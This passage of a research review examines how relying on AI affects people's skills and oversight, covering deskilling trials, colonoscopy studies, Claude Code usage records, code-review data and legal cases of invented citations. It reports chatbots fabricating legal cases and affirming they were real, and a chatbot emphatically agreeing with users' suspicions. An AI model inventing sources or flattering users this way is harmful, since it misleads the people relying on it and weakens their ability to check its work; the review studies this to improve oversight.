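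In the four-week study, the researchers had a language model label the tactics the chatbot used in each conversation. On fake items, guiding questions correlated with slightly lower accuracy during the conversation (−0.18) and higher accuracy afterwards, without AI (0.29). This would make sense if questions make people do the thinking. But all the participants had the same chatbot, and its tactics depended partly on what they wrote. Someone who gives reasons for a judgement invites questions about those reasons, and may be good at spotting fakes anyway. With around 20 tactics and several measures of accuracy, a few correlations of this size would also occur by chance. A proper test would randomly assign people to a chatbot that gives answers or one that asks questions, then measure their accuracy without AI.

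### Learning something for the first time

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues came close to that test in "Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning" (2025), a trial with about a thousand high-school pupils in Turkey. "Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation" (2026) reports that pupils who practised mathematics with a plain GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than pupils without AI, and then 17% worse on an exam taken without AI.

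Another group had a GPT-4 tutor that gave hints written with teachers' help and withheld the answer. These pupils did better still in practice, and in the exam they scored about the same as pupils who had never had AI. The safeguards therefore removed most of the harm, but the large gains in practice didn't turn into extra learning. The tutor's instructions also contained the correct solutions, while the plain chatbot had to work them out and often made mistakes, so some of the benefit may have come from the tutor's accuracy.

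Adults learning at work show a similar pattern. In "How AI Impacts Skill Formation" (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library (a package of ready-made code). A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant. On a later quiz without AI, the AI group averaged about 50% and the others about 67%. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) notes that the AI group didn't finish significantly faster, and that the developers who delegated the work to the AI had the lowest scores. Only access to the AI was randomised, so the comparison between ways of using it has the same weakness as the one in the fractions trial.

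The lack of a time saving is surprising, since speed is the usual reason for accepting some loss of learning. Writing questions and reading replies takes time, and the tasks were short. An agent that wrote all the code would presumably save more time but give the developer less practice.

AI can also improve unaided skill when the person still does the practising. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a trial in which 968 people practised responding with empathy in conversation. An AI assessed and guided them but never did the task for them. They improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures.

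"Your Brain on ChatGPT" (2025) is the best-known study of AI and learning, but among the weakest. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 54 people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connections between brain regions, and many of them couldn't quote from essays they had just written. In a final session, people who had used ChatGPT wrote without it, but only 18 participants returned. In a published comment, Milan Stankovic and colleagues criticised the sample size, the analysis of the brain recordings and inconsistencies in the reported results. Weaker connections during the task also don't show that people have become less able to think, because a person who lets a machine write an essay will naturally do less thinking during it.

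### Colonoscopy before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI systems for colonoscopy mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. After that, the date of an examination determined whether doctors used the AI. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average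 of almost 28 years' experience.

| | Examinations | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The six-point fall in unaided detection is unlikely to be due to chance. Its confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change, so if the doctors were missing more growths, the additional ones were probably smaller.

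After the AI arrived, the share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas was about three percentage points higher with it than without it. But the share found with AI (bottom row) was still lower than the same doctors had achieved without it a few months earlier, although this difference could be chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may also have exaggerated the benefit of AI, by comparing doctors using AI with doctors whose unaided work had already suffered from using it. An analysis of 20 such trials had put the benefit at 8.1 points.

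But the detection rate with AI was also lower, which suggests a less alarming explanation, that something other than AI reduced the number of adenomas found on both kinds of day. One possible cause, according to the researchers, is that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Patients from the waiting lists may have differed from earlier ones in ways that age and sex don't capture, and the clinics hadn't recorded why more than a third of patients came.

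In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argues that the heavier workload could have lowered detection rates by leaving doctors tired or short of time. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to check this. The two clinics with the highest initial detection rates also had the largest falls, as one would expect if those initial rates had been high partly by luck.

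An observational comparison like this can't separate the effect of AI from other changes that winter. Data from clinics that didn't introduce AI would have helped. If their detection rates also fell after the screening programme stopped, AI would be a poor explanation for the decline. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of lost skill.

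A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least five millimetres. (A polyp is any growth on the bowel wall, and adenomas are one kind.)

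| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors hardly changed. The inexperienced ones did better with AI, but most of their apparent gain after its removal disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination. The three who had found polyps least often at the start did only 14 to 25 examinations each in the last phase, which raised the group's average.

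The Norwegian result doesn't refute the Polish one. For experienced doctors, it is compatible with a change between a fall of about five points and a rise of about two. These doctors also got no measurable benefit from the AI, perhaps because they paid little attention to it, and people who don't rely on a tool are unlikely to lose skill by using it. In addition, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they were tested, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the Polish effect, if real, may fade once doctors stop using AI.

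The results for inexperienced doctors are harder to interpret. The trial may have included too few of their examinations after AI was removed to detect a modest change. An average of about 17 months also passed between their first and last phases. They might have been expected to improve in that time, but there was no comparison group of trainees working without AI throughout to show by how much. If trainees normally improve a lot, an unchanged score could mean that AI slowed their learning. By contrast, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report better results in later colonoscopies for trainees who had learned with AI. But their study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

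### Lost, never learned, or not trying

A low score without AI can have three causes, although people often describe all these results as deskilling. The person may have lost a skill they once had. They may never have acquired it because the AI did the work they would have learned from, a problem that a 2026 paper on medical training calls "never-skilling". Or they may still have the skill but have stopped making the effort to use it.

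These explanations predict different things.

| Explanation | Score compared with the person's own before AI | Paying for right answers | Going back to work without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill lost | Lower | Helps little | Recovers, faster than a beginner learns |
| Skill never acquired | About the same, while others improve | Helps little | Improves at a beginner's pace |
| Effort withheld | Lower | Closes much of the gap | Recovers almost at once |

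To tell them apart, researchers would test everyone first, then randomly assign them to work with or without AI for some months. In a final test without AI, they would pay a random half of each group for right answers, and they would repeat the test after several weeks of unaided work. Payment would probably help both groups, as it seemed to do for the puzzle solvers in Shaw and Nave's third study, so researchers would check whether it narrows the difference between the groups.

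None of the studies here did all of this. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work for a period with AI and a period without it, in random order. This design would account for the suspended screening programme and the waiting lists. It wouldn't by itself distinguish a doctor who can no longer see small polyps from one who has stopped looking for them, since both would find fewer on days without AI.

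Some explanations can still be ruled out for individual studies. The developers who learned a new library had no knowledge of it to lose, so their low scores can't be deskilling in the strict sense. The Turkish pupils were also still learning, and the most likely cause of their poor exam results is missed practice. The adults in the fractions trials had learned fractions at school and almost certainly didn't forget them in ten minutes. They skipped more problems, which suggests less effort, and their extra mistakes may come from the warm-up they missed. In the news study, people did relatively better at the start of each session than after using the chatbot, which also fits a temporary effect.

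The Polish doctors are the only clear case in which established experts might have lost a skill. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose it in three months, and thinks the doctors may have changed their habits instead. Fortune (2025) reports that Marcin Romańczyk, who helped lead the study, was surprised by the result and suspects that over-reliance on AI was part of the cause. There is some evidence for a change of habit. In one experiment that the researchers cite, doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when the AI was on. In another, readers of breast scans detected less when they expected AI support. Both results are consistent with people searching less thoroughly, a habit they could presumably reverse.

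There is therefore fairly good evidence that people learn less when AI does their practice for them, and that some try less hard just after losing access to AI. There is little evidence on whether using AI makes established experts forget what they know. Huang and Vishnoi's model of falling skill, described in the section on theory, assumes that experts do forget, at a rate nobody has yet measured.

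### Whether losing a skill matters

Few people mind that they can no longer do long division. If a tool does a job better than a person and is always available, losing the skill does not make the results worse, and people can use the practice time for something else. Allan Tucker, another professor who commented for Science Media Centre Spain, sums up this side of the colonoscopy debate as "who cares if more cancer is identified".

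The argument is strongest where the AI is clearly better than the person and someone can verify its results independently. In the experiments described earlier, people who reviewed a more accurate system's answers often made the results worse. An employer in that position might reasonably remove the reviewer and stop worrying about the reviewer's skills. But the Polish clinics aren't a good example, because doctors there did no better with AI than they had before it arrived.

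Liu and colleagues reply that some skills are steps towards others. A calculator can add fractions, but a pupil who never understands them will struggle with algebra. This is a good reason to protect children's practice, but it applies less to a working adult who already knows algebra or will never need it.

For adults, a better answer is that the argument fails where the person is there to catch the tool's errors. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 950 right. A skilled reviewer catches 60% of its 50 errors and wrongly overrules 1% of its right answers, so about 30 decisions end up wrong. If her skill fades and she catches only 20% of the errors, about 50 end up wrong, the same as if the employer had not paid for a reviewer. A manager might not notice their combined accuracy falling from 97% to 95%, but the number of mistakes has risen by two thirds.

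In colonoscopy, the AI can't always make up for a decline in a doctor's unaided skill. If it fails to mark a polyp, only the doctor can find it, and the Polish study measured doctors' ability to find polyps without AI. False alarms are easier to correct, because the doctor can look again and a laboratory can examine any tissue she removes. Tucker makes the related point that a biased system, if unsupervised, could repeat the same mistake across a huge number of patients.

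People can sometimes catch errors without being able to do the whole job. Someone who has forgotten long division can still see that 4,000 divided by 20 isn't 2,000, because a rough sense of size is enough. The analyst at the ministry may not need to write regression code from memory, but she needs to know that dropping the adults changes the question. People can reasonably lose some skills and keep the ones they need for checking, if they can tell which those are.

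Withdrawal studies give only indirect evidence on whether people can catch an AI's mistakes, because most of them test whether people can do the task alone. The news study left out the items that its chatbot got wrong, so its participants never had to catch a mistake. Shen and Tamkin's quiz comes closest to a direct test because it included questions on debugging (finding out why code fails), and the gap between the groups was widest on those questions. A developer who delegates to a coding agent needs that skill most when the agent's code is wrong.

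## Usage records, surveys and documented failures

In experiments, people may check an agent's work more carefully than usual because they know researchers are watching, or less carefully because nothing real depends on it. Records of ordinary use avoid both problems and cover far more people. But they rarely show whether the finished work was right, and they can't show how well someone would have done without the AI. They are most useful for estimating how much the person contributed.

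### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the source of the earlier figures on automatic approval in Claude Code, compares new users with people who have used it for about 750 sessions. Experienced users use automatic approval more, but they also interrupt more. People with around 10 sessions stop the agent in 5% of turns (a turn is the work it does in response to one message), compared with about 9% for more experienced people.

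Anthropic thinks experienced users still oversee agents, but in a different way. Suppose an agent needs 30 commands to repair a program. A beginner clicks "yes" 30 times, perhaps without understanding the commands. An experienced developer lets the agent run, watches, and stops it when it starts to edit the wrong file. She may have more control than the beginner, even though she hasn't approved any commands. Clicking "yes" is also weak evidence that a user has checked a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests to run a command but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes.

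The explanation is plausible, but the data don't establish it. The autonomy study gives the two rates separately, so they may describe different people. Some experienced users may approve everything automatically without looking, while others watch closely and interrupt often. Not every interruption is a correction, either. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to correct the agent or supply missing technical context, and 17% were because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input. The Decoder describes the rise in interruptions as slight.

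The comparison also does not separate the effect of learning from that of selection. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it in February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was averaging at least five a day. These heavy users may have been comfortable with automatic approval from the start.

Human supervision seems to be least common on the most complex tasks. Among agents that Anthropic's customers build on its models, some human involvement was visible in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds, because the language model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement when there was none. Only 0.8% of actions looked irreversible, which is reassuring, but a model made that classification too, and it had no information about the customer's wider system.

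Part of the oversight comes from the agent itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask a question more often than people interrupt it. About a third of its stops offer the user a choice between approaches, and the user then chooses from a list the agent drew up.

### Who decides what

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer to measuring the person's contribution, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or the agent. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, and about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

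A transcript can overstate the person's role in decisions, even when this division of labour looks sensible. If an agent argues for measuring yield per hectare and the analyst types "agreed", a reader could reasonably count the decision as hers. But the agent may have swayed her more than she realised, as often happened to experts in the farm cooperative trial. Some decisions that look like execution, such as which column of employment data to use, also determine the answer.

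The same model rated how well users seemed to know the subject of each task. Novices' sessions ended in verified success (backed by evidence such as passing tests) 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or above. When a session ran into trouble, novices failed without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for the rest. Each instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions, compared with five for novices.

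These results fit the idea that people need some knowledge of a subject to steer an agent and catch its mistakes, and that a working knowledge is nearly as good as mastery. However, the ratings of a user's expertise and of the session's success come from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was that the user corrected the agent more than the agent corrected the user, so a session that went well could make its user look more expert. Anthropic compared sessions on similar work of similar value, which helps rule out some other explanations but not this one. Its researchers also couldn't see whether anyone later used the code.

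### Handing over personal judgements

Many of the decisions that people bring to a chatbot have no objective test of whether they are right. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026) studied 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. They looked for conversations that could lead a person to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. A language model graded each risk as none, mild, moderate or severe. The grades for judgements and actions were roughly as follows.

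| | Value judgements | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | The user sometimes asks what the AI thinks is right, but keeps the final say | The user asks for direction on minor decisions, such as when to send a message |
| Moderate | The user regularly asks the AI to judge right and wrong | The user hands over some significant decisions and keeps asking what to do |
| Severe | The user leaves moral judgement to the AI as a rule | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life |

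Each of the three kinds of severe case occurred in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. The most common, at 0.076%, was severe risk of false beliefs, usually because the chatbot emphatically agreed with something the user already suspected.

The low average partly reflects what people use Claude for. About 40% of the conversations were about software, and fewer than 1% of those carried a moderate or severe risk of any kind. The rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where typical cases included people who asked for the exact wording of messages to a partner and apparently sent them unchanged.

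These grades describe a risk, because a transcript seldom shows what a person's values are or what happened next. Sharma and colleagues also looked for actual harm, and in 0.018% of conversations they found evidence that someone had acted against their own values. For example, a person might send a message the AI had drafted, then return to say that "it wasn't me". The true figure is almost certainly higher, since most people who regret a message have no reason to tell the chatbot that wrote it.

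The figures for severe cases are also reported to more decimal places than their accuracy justifies. The grading model came within one level of human graders more than 95% of the time, but this measure counts it as agreement when one grades a case "moderate" and the other "severe". Severe cases are so rare that moving a small share of the moderate cases up a level could double the number of severe ones.

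Sharma and colleagues stress that asking for direction isn't harmful in itself. People defer to doctors and parents, often rightly, and nearly everyone who let the AI make moral judgements had asked it to. But people gave a thumbs-up to the riskier conversations more often than to others, which should worry a company that relies on user ratings. Ratings record how people feel at the end of a chat, before they have acted on it, for example by sending a message.

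### Twice the output at one software company

Researchers can learn more about quality from usage records when they can follow the work after the session ends. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the shared code.

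*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times the baseline. AI use probably explains much but not all of this increase. The researchers compared developers before and after they took up AI, relative to colleagues in the same months, and estimated that their output rose to about 1.46 times its earlier level.

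The usual warning signs did not appear. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which the researchers regard as essentially flat. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. But the way the company checked its code had changed a great deal.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
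| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Only a human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

Although the shares fell, people did more reviewing in total. The company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. If the percentages refer to the same starting period, people commented on about two thirds more pull requests. But the number that no human reviewed grew about ninefold.

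Reviewers don't seem to have trusted AI code more than human code. Among changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review as the others. They drew about 9% more comments and took around 20% longer between first review and merging. A shortage of reviewers' time explains the decline better than automation bias does, though by the end about 90% of pull requests were labelled as AI-written, which left few others for comparison.

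### What a flat revert rate can show

A revert requires a defect, somebody who notices it, and a decision to undo the whole change instead of patching it. If *d* is the share of changes with a serious defect, *n* the chance that someone soon notices it, and *r* the chance that they respond with a revert, then

share of changes reverted = *d* × *n* × *r*

Suppose that 4% of changes have a serious defect, people notice half of these, and they revert half of the ones they notice. They will then revert 1% of all changes. If defects double to 8% and people notice only a quarter of them, the revert rate is still 1%. This could easily happen when people read less of the code. People may also revert a smaller share of the defects they notice, because an agent can write a patch in minutes instead.

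Growth in the number of pull requests also lowers the measured revert rate. He and colleagues divided each month's reverts by that month's pull requests, but some of those reverts undo changes from earlier months, when there were fewer pull requests. They note this dilution and add that revert counts exclude undetected defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain.

The flat rate of undone changes makes it unlikely that AI filled the company's code with changes that visibly broke things, because developers would have had to undo many more of them. The researchers also found that, in the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same project than a new feature. They describe this evidence as coarse because they couldn't tell whether a fix concerned the same piece of code.

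The decline in human review also doesn't show that quality fell. The AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or people may never have caught many of the defects that lead to reverts. In either case, results would have held up while the human contribution shrank, as with the invented analyst in section 1 who stopped checking a better agent. Deciding between these explanations would require counts of the defects reviewers caught before and after the change, which the company's records don't show.

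The company was also unusually well suited to AI. It set no limit on spending on coding tools, and the gains were concentrated in newer code. Its near-doubling of output is therefore a poor guide to what an average firm would achieve.

### Reviews of public code

Studies of public code seem to disagree about how often people skip reviewing AI's work. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests made jointly by people and AI closed without explicit review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) finds that the typical project merges almost no code without a review, whether a person or an agent wrote it.

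These studies cover different projects, but both results could be true of the same set of projects. If nine projects each reviewed all ten of their pull requests and a tenth merged 910 without review, the median project would skip no reviews, yet 91% of all pull requests would go unreviewed. The median project shows how most teams behave, but finding out how most of the code gets merged requires pooling all the pull requests.

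*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 points lower. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so it probably comes from a few people who submit a lot of AI-written code. Some of those people may never have had much of their code reviewed. Contributors the researchers class as "fleet operators" had a review rate of only about 50% in early 2024, before the data contained any detectable AI-written code.

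Teams also seem to choose which changes to review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* reports that, among projects that merge some work without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests go unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. The researchers suggest that teams base this choice on perceived risk. That is reasonable, but tests may be a bad place to skip review. A faulty test does no immediate damage, but it can let later defects through, including those in code that the same agent writes.

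### What people say about their own checking

Logs can show that a reviewer approved a change without comment, but not whether she read it. For "The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking" (2025), Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues instead surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 occasions when they had used AI at work and reported thinking critically on about 59% of them. Those more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those more confident in their own ability reported more.

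When people thought critically, they mostly described checking facts, fitting the AI's answer to their purpose and steering the AI towards a better one. When they didn't, they often said the task was minor, they were short of time or they didn't know enough to improve the answer. Only the last reason is clearly a problem, since a minor task such as finding a synonym doesn't require reflecting on the reply.

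Lee and colleagues didn't measure whether the AI's outputs were right, so they couldn't separate well-founded confidence from over-reliance. Confidence in AI may make people careless, but a person may also be confident because the AI is good at that particular task, in which case checking less is sensible.

Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 for "How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic" (2025). They said they used Claude in about 60% of their work, but most said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of it. They preferred to delegate tasks that were dull, low-stakes or easy to check. Some worried about losing the coding skills they needed to supervise Claude.

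This is consistent with the finding that Claude makes about 80% of the execution decisions if "fully delegate" means handing over work without checking it. A developer can let an agent write every line and still feel that she has to read the result. The survey is also over a year old, and the same people might give a higher figure now. Anthropic's autonomy study found that between August and December 2025, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

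The public's wishes are more varied. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults how much of a task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. Each person rated nine of 45 tasks, one from each of nine areas of life. They chose "the entire amount" in 15% of ratings and "none" in 16%, and the remaining ratings fell in between.

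People were most willing to delegate travel and communication, and least willing to delegate mental health and emotional support, where 32% of ratings were "none". Trust in the AI was the strongest predictor of delegation. With other factors held constant, each extra point of trust went with nearly half a point more delegation, both on five-point scales. People worried about privacy much more for some tasks than others, but this concern made no measurable difference after controlling for the other factors. Those who feared that delegating a task would make life less fulfilling wanted to delegate less of it.

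Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want the AI to do much of the work while they keep the final say. Some participants wrote this, including one who wanted an AI to find appointment times but ask before confirming any. Yet only 8.8% of the usable written answers explicitly asked to review, approve or override what the AI did, and 3.3% asked for sources, reasons or proof that it had done the job. People may have taken such control for granted, since the question asked how the AI should perform the task, but the figures are weak evidence that they would insist on that control or use it.

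People wanted the AI to do everything more often for communication (25% of ratings) than for any other area. Some Claude users regretted messages they had sent, which suggests that a single rating for all communication hides the difference between confirming a dentist's appointment and ending a relationship.

### The limits of self-report

Surveys are useful for learning what people want and why they say they check, but not how well they check, because nobody can report an error they missed. For example, a lawyer who caught two invented cases but missed eight others would remember having been careful.

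People also misjudge effects they experience directly. The developers in METR's study believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. When the same person rates both their confidence in an AI and their own critical thinking, their general attitude towards the technology can influence both answers and create a correlation between them. Employees of a company that sells an AI may also have reasons to praise it, or to insist that they themselves are still needed.

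Answers to hypothetical questions are also harder to interpret. Wheeler and colleagues asked people to imagine an AI that could do the whole task, which removes the main practical worry about handing it over. About 88% of their participants considered themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about AI, so their answers may not match those of the wider public.

### Three failures of checking

The best-documented failures involve invented sources, because anyone can look up a source and find that it doesn't exist.

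In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury lawsuit against an airline in New York, the passenger's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to find supporting cases. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the March 2023 filing because Schwartz couldn't practise in that federal court. LoDuca read it for style but didn't look up the cases, six of which didn't exist. The airline's lawyers said they couldn't find them, and the judge asked for copies. Schwartz had meanwhile asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and the reply was yes. The lawyers then gave the court extracts that ChatGPT had generated. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

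Schwartz did check, but he used the tool that had made the error, as some of the consultants did when they asked GPT-4 to verify its recommendation. LoDuca's signature was supposed to be a second check, but his legal responsibility for what he signed didn't ensure that he checked it.

*Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 California case, shows how checks can be missed when work passes between two organisations. A lawyer at one firm used several AI tools, including some made for legal research, to produce an outline for a brief. He sent it to colleagues at a second, much larger firm, who used its contents in the brief without knowing where they came from. Nobody at either firm looked up the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong in some way, and at least two of the authorities didn't exist.

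Michael Wilner, the retired judge handling the dispute, noticed the errors because he found the brief's arguments interesting and tried to read the cases it cited. He asked the lawyers about two of them. His questions were a reason to doubt every citation, but the lawyers removed only those two and sent back a brief that still contained other AI-generated errors. Wilner ordered the firms to pay about $31,000.

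In the third case, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a computer system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The report, which the department published in 2025, cited academic works that didn't exist and attributed a quotation to a court judgment that doesn't contain it. Deloitte later disclosed that its staff had used GPT-4o in preparing the report, but didn't say publicly which passages the model had written.

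Chris Rudge, a welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, found the errors. The report credited one of his colleagues with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. Looking up each reference would have exposed the problem, but evidently neither Deloitte nor the department did this before publication. In October 2025 Deloitte issued a corrected version and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee.

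The department said that the report's substance and recommendations hadn't changed. That may well be true, which would limit the practical harm. But if removing the cited evidence didn't change the conclusions, readers may wonder how much those conclusions depended on it.

In all three cases, the person who found the error was outside the team that had made it and had a reason to open the source. Opposing lawyers look for weaknesses, Wilner wanted to read the cases, and Rudge knew the field. Each needed only minutes. A badly chosen comparison group in the consulting report could have affected the recommendations more, but an outsider would have needed the data and several days to find it.

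Cases like these are therefore not enough to calculate a failure rate. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public list of hundreds of court decisions about AI-invented material. To calculate a rate from it, he would need to know how many filings lawyers had prepared with AI and how many of those contained errors that nobody caught. The list may grow because more lawyers use AI, because they check less, or because judges and opponents have learned to look up every citation.

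## Tests of ways to delegate without losing judgement

In all three cases, outsiders caught the invented sources after the work had left the team that produced it. Researchers have tested several ways to help people catch such errors earlier. A useful test measures how often people accept right outputs as well as wrong ones, since a remedy may only make people warier of all outputs.

### Making people think first

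People who see an AI's answer early tend to start from it and adjust too little. An interface can interrupt this by making them think before they see or accept the answer. Designers call such interfaces cognitive forcing functions and borrowed the idea from fields such as medicine, where a doctor may have to name a second possible diagnosis before settling on the first.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion straight away, with an explanation. Others saw it only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button.

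| Removed the right ingredient | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing cut over-reliance on the AI's errors from 64% to 48%, but it made no detectable difference to overall accuracy. The averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% on questions the AI got right. On these figures, forcing raises accuracy by 19 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by five when the AI is right, so it improves overall accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 79% of the time. That threshold is very rough because the five-point drop could be due to chance. Still, forcing becomes less useful as the AI improves, because there are fewer AI errors to guard against and more questions on which forcing can lower accuracy.

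The three kinds of forcing did about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a short wait. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested deciding first with 19 veterinary radiologists in "Who Goes First?" (2022). Those who recorded a provisional reading before seeing the AI's reading agreed with the AI less often, whether the AI was right or wrong. The ChatBench workers, who also answered first, relied too little on GPT-4o.

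A second drawback is that people don't like being forced to think. In the meal experiment, participants handled the AI's mistakes best with the interfaces they liked and trusted least. These interfaces also mostly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. If employees can choose their own tools, the ones who most need such an interface may be the first to switch it off.

The most encouraging recent result comes from *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), a classroom study in which university students wrote a short proposal for analysing data and then each received eight AI suggestions for improving it. Four suggestions were sound. The other four had deliberate flaws, such as a made-up theory with fictitious references, or advice to use irrelevant data. The main comparison involved 129 students, and a randomly chosen group of them had to write a reason for accepting or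 rejecting each suggestion.

Students who gave no reasons accepted 65% of the flawed suggestions and 81% of the sound ones. Those who had to give reasons accepted 41% and 86%, which raised correct decisions from 58% to about 73%. In the meal experiment, by contrast, forcing seemed to make people do worse when the AI was right. But the students who gave reasons still accepted two in five flawed suggestions, and many of their reasons were superficial. Requiring reasons may also help less when the AI argues well. In the farm cooperative trial, most analysts justified their choices by repeating the agent's arguments.

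Other tests have gone less well. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work suggesting that forcing can even worsen automation bias.

The test closest to agents' work concerns the plans they show before they start. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind each step of the plan. Another had to say how the result would change if a key step were different. A third did both, and a fourth did neither.

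People who answered the question about assumptions over-relied least, but they differed reliably only from the "what if" group, which over-relied most, and not from people who answered no questions. The abstract nevertheless describes the assumptions question as the most effective at reducing over-reliance. An adjusted analysis in the same paper ranks the four groups for accuracy in the reverse order of the raw figures, possibly because the researchers swapped the codes for right and wrong in one of the two. Until someone explains the reversal, the experiment is weak evidence that such questions help.

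### Explanations and stated doubt

Heydari cites experiments in which having an AI explain its reasoning made people accept more of its recommendations without making them better at telling right ones from wrong ones. A model can usually write a plausible explanation for a wrong answer, as the consultants with the brand case discovered.

Across five studies with 731 people, cited in *AI Watchdog*, explanations helped when they made checking easier than doing the task. If an AI draws a route through a maze, for example, a person can check it in seconds by following the line, but might take minutes to find a route. A paragraph on why an estimate should cover only teenagers doesn't save an analyst that effort, because she would have to think through the whole choice herself to check it.

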